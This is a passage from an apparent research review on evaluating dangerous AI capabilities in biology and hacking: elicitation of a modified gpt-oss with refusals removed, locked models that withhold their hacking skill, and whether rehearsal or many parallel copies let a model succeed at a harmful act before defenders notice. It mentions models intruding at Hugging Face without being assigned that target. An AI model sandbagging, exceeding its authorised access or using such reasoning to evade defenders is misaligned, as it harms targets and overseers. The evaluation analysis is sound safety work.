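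On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on the test of tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its improvement to removing refusals and adding web search. Elicitation in this case therefore mostly meant getting the model to answer and giving it access to documents, and the extra training in biology contributed less.

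For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 challenges from security competitions, in which a player must break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, which could be chance. On simulated networks, which require a chain of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four points. The modified model didn't try to search the web in 74% of its attempts, and searching helped it make progress in only 4%.

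OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The conclusion is well supported for this model and these methods, and the training went well beyond prompting alone. But the results are still a lower bound on what the model could do, because the hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software and the agent's tools were basic. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues say that restoring it might have helped more than RL did.

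METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, recommended that evaluators do some basic elicitation, then treat the remaining failures that seem easy to fix differently from the rest. By that standard, some of gpt-oss's hacking failures are weak evidence of inability. The model misjudged time limits, sent badly formed commands to its tools and gave up on promising approaches, none of which is a gap in its knowledge of security. But OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, so these problems may not have been easy to fix in that model. Later models have largely overcome them, as the results for Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro show.

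Taylor and colleagues go further than METR's older guidance and recommend training a model directly on the kind of task in the test. This makes testers less likely to miss a skill, but it also gives the model practice, so anyone who wants to know what reading alone achieved should first test a copy without that training. CSIS adds that evaluators should report their tests' limitations and compare what particular people could do with and without the model, since a novice and a well-equipped laboratory have very different abilities without it.

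### Could harmless practice unlock a dangerous description?

Training a model on dangerous tasks could make it more dangerous, so testers have good reason to avoid it. In the study Programming by Backprop, practice on some described procedures enabled models to carry out others that they had only read about. If this also holds for dangerous skills, practice on harmless laboratory procedures or ordinary programs might bring out a dangerous procedure described in the training text. Testers could then look for the skill without demonstrating it to the model.

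By the same reasoning, the test could create the skill, and a developer could create it by accident by training a model on harmless work of a similar kind. Cook and colleagues give a related warning that instructions in training data could produce unintended behaviour later.

The cipher experiment is the closest to this scenario. Before the model read the ciphers' code, it had practised on 500 ordinary programming problems, so the practice didn't have to involve ciphers. Dangerous projects usually combine several procedures, so it also matters that models could run two programs in sequence after learning each separately, although less capable models needed to write out their reasoning to do so.

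But the evidence comes from small, artificial tasks. The programs were exact and the test questions referred to each one by name, whereas a real account of a dangerous procedure may be vague, scattered over many documents and missing a step. Even on these tasks, models did better with the text in the prompt, so a tester who only wants to know whether a model can follow a dangerous procedure might learn more by giving it the document.

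The order of training also weakens the analogy. A model reads most descriptions in pretraining, before it practises anything, as in the study's retroactive order. That order gave no clear advantage on the familiar Leetcode problems. Harmless practice may still help with skills that pretraining text covers well, but there is little evidence that it does so by activating particular descriptions.

Results on locked models are mixed as well. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered a skill by training on a different subject. Taylor and colleagues had less success with the model that withheld only its hacking skill. Training it on general reasoning questions raised its reasoning score by seven points but did not improve its hacking. Training on a harmless substitute task can therefore fail to reveal a skill that one direct demonstration would restore.

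The strongest support comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking, but ordinary coding is so similar to hacking that practising one is almost practising the other. In biology, the corresponding practice would be laboratory work, and answering more questions about that work may not replace it.

A tester could check whether practice reveals a skill or creates it by comparing pairs of models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on the full text and one on filtered text. The tester would give both the same harmless practice and measure each before and after. If only the model trained on the full text improved, the practice would have activated something it had read. If both improved equally, the practice itself would have taught the skill. The experiment would work just as well with an unusual but harmless procedure in place of a dangerous one, and nobody seems to have run it at a realistic scale.

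### Retrying in private and succeeding the first time

A low success rate matters less when failed attempts have few consequences. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges at least once. The figure is rough because they extended a curve fitted to smaller numbers of attempts. They think a well-funded attacker could feasibly make that many attempts when searching open-source code on a private computer, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

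For misuse of the first kind, testers should give the model many attempts and count any success that the attacker could recognise. A score based on one attempt would badly understate the danger. The attacker can also read the errors, change the instructions and switch models, so even many identical attempts may achieve less than a determined attacker could.

The case for reassurance is strongest when a model, acting for a person or on its own, must carry out a harmful act correctly on the first attempt without having practised it. Such an act usually has several steps, so even a modest chance of error at each one makes completing them all unlikely, and the model would have had no earlier failure to learn from. A failed attempt could also alert people who would then prevent a second one. On this view, a model that has only read about a dangerous act is likely to be noticed before it succeeds.

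This argument assumes that the model has had no practice before the real attempt. But a model with a copy of the target's software can rehearse against it, much as a model with the rules of Connect Four can practise in a simulator. It may also have practised nearly every step during ordinary training. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved exploiting a previously unknown flaw, gaining further privileges and moving between systems. The models succeeded even though nobody had assigned them that target. They could presumably also try things and see the results as they went, so what looks like a single attempt from outside may contain many smaller ones.

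Running many copies of a model can also undermine the argument. If 1,000 copies each made one independent attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. But defenders could notice the hundreds of failed attempts, so this helps an attacker only where failures are hard to detect or defenders respond slowly.

Rehearsing in a simulation helps less when the simulation leaves out something that decides the outcome. A private copy of a program behaves like the original, but it doesn't include the defenders who are watching the real one. A simulated cell culture would be a worse guide, because the model would have to build it from the same incomplete descriptions it was trying to get beyond. In a laboratory, a model therefore seems much less likely to succeed even once without rehearsal than it does on a computer network, at least while people or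 slow equipment have to carry out each experiment.

Testers could measure how much rehearsal helps. They could hold back a simulated network, let one copy of a model practise on a replica it had built from documentation, and give another copy only the documentation. Each copy would then get one attempt at the held-back network, and the testers would repeat this with enough different networks to estimate each group's success rate. If the copies that rehearsed did much better, a low first-attempt score from a model that had only read the documentation would be weak evidence that it couldn't succeed after rehearsing.
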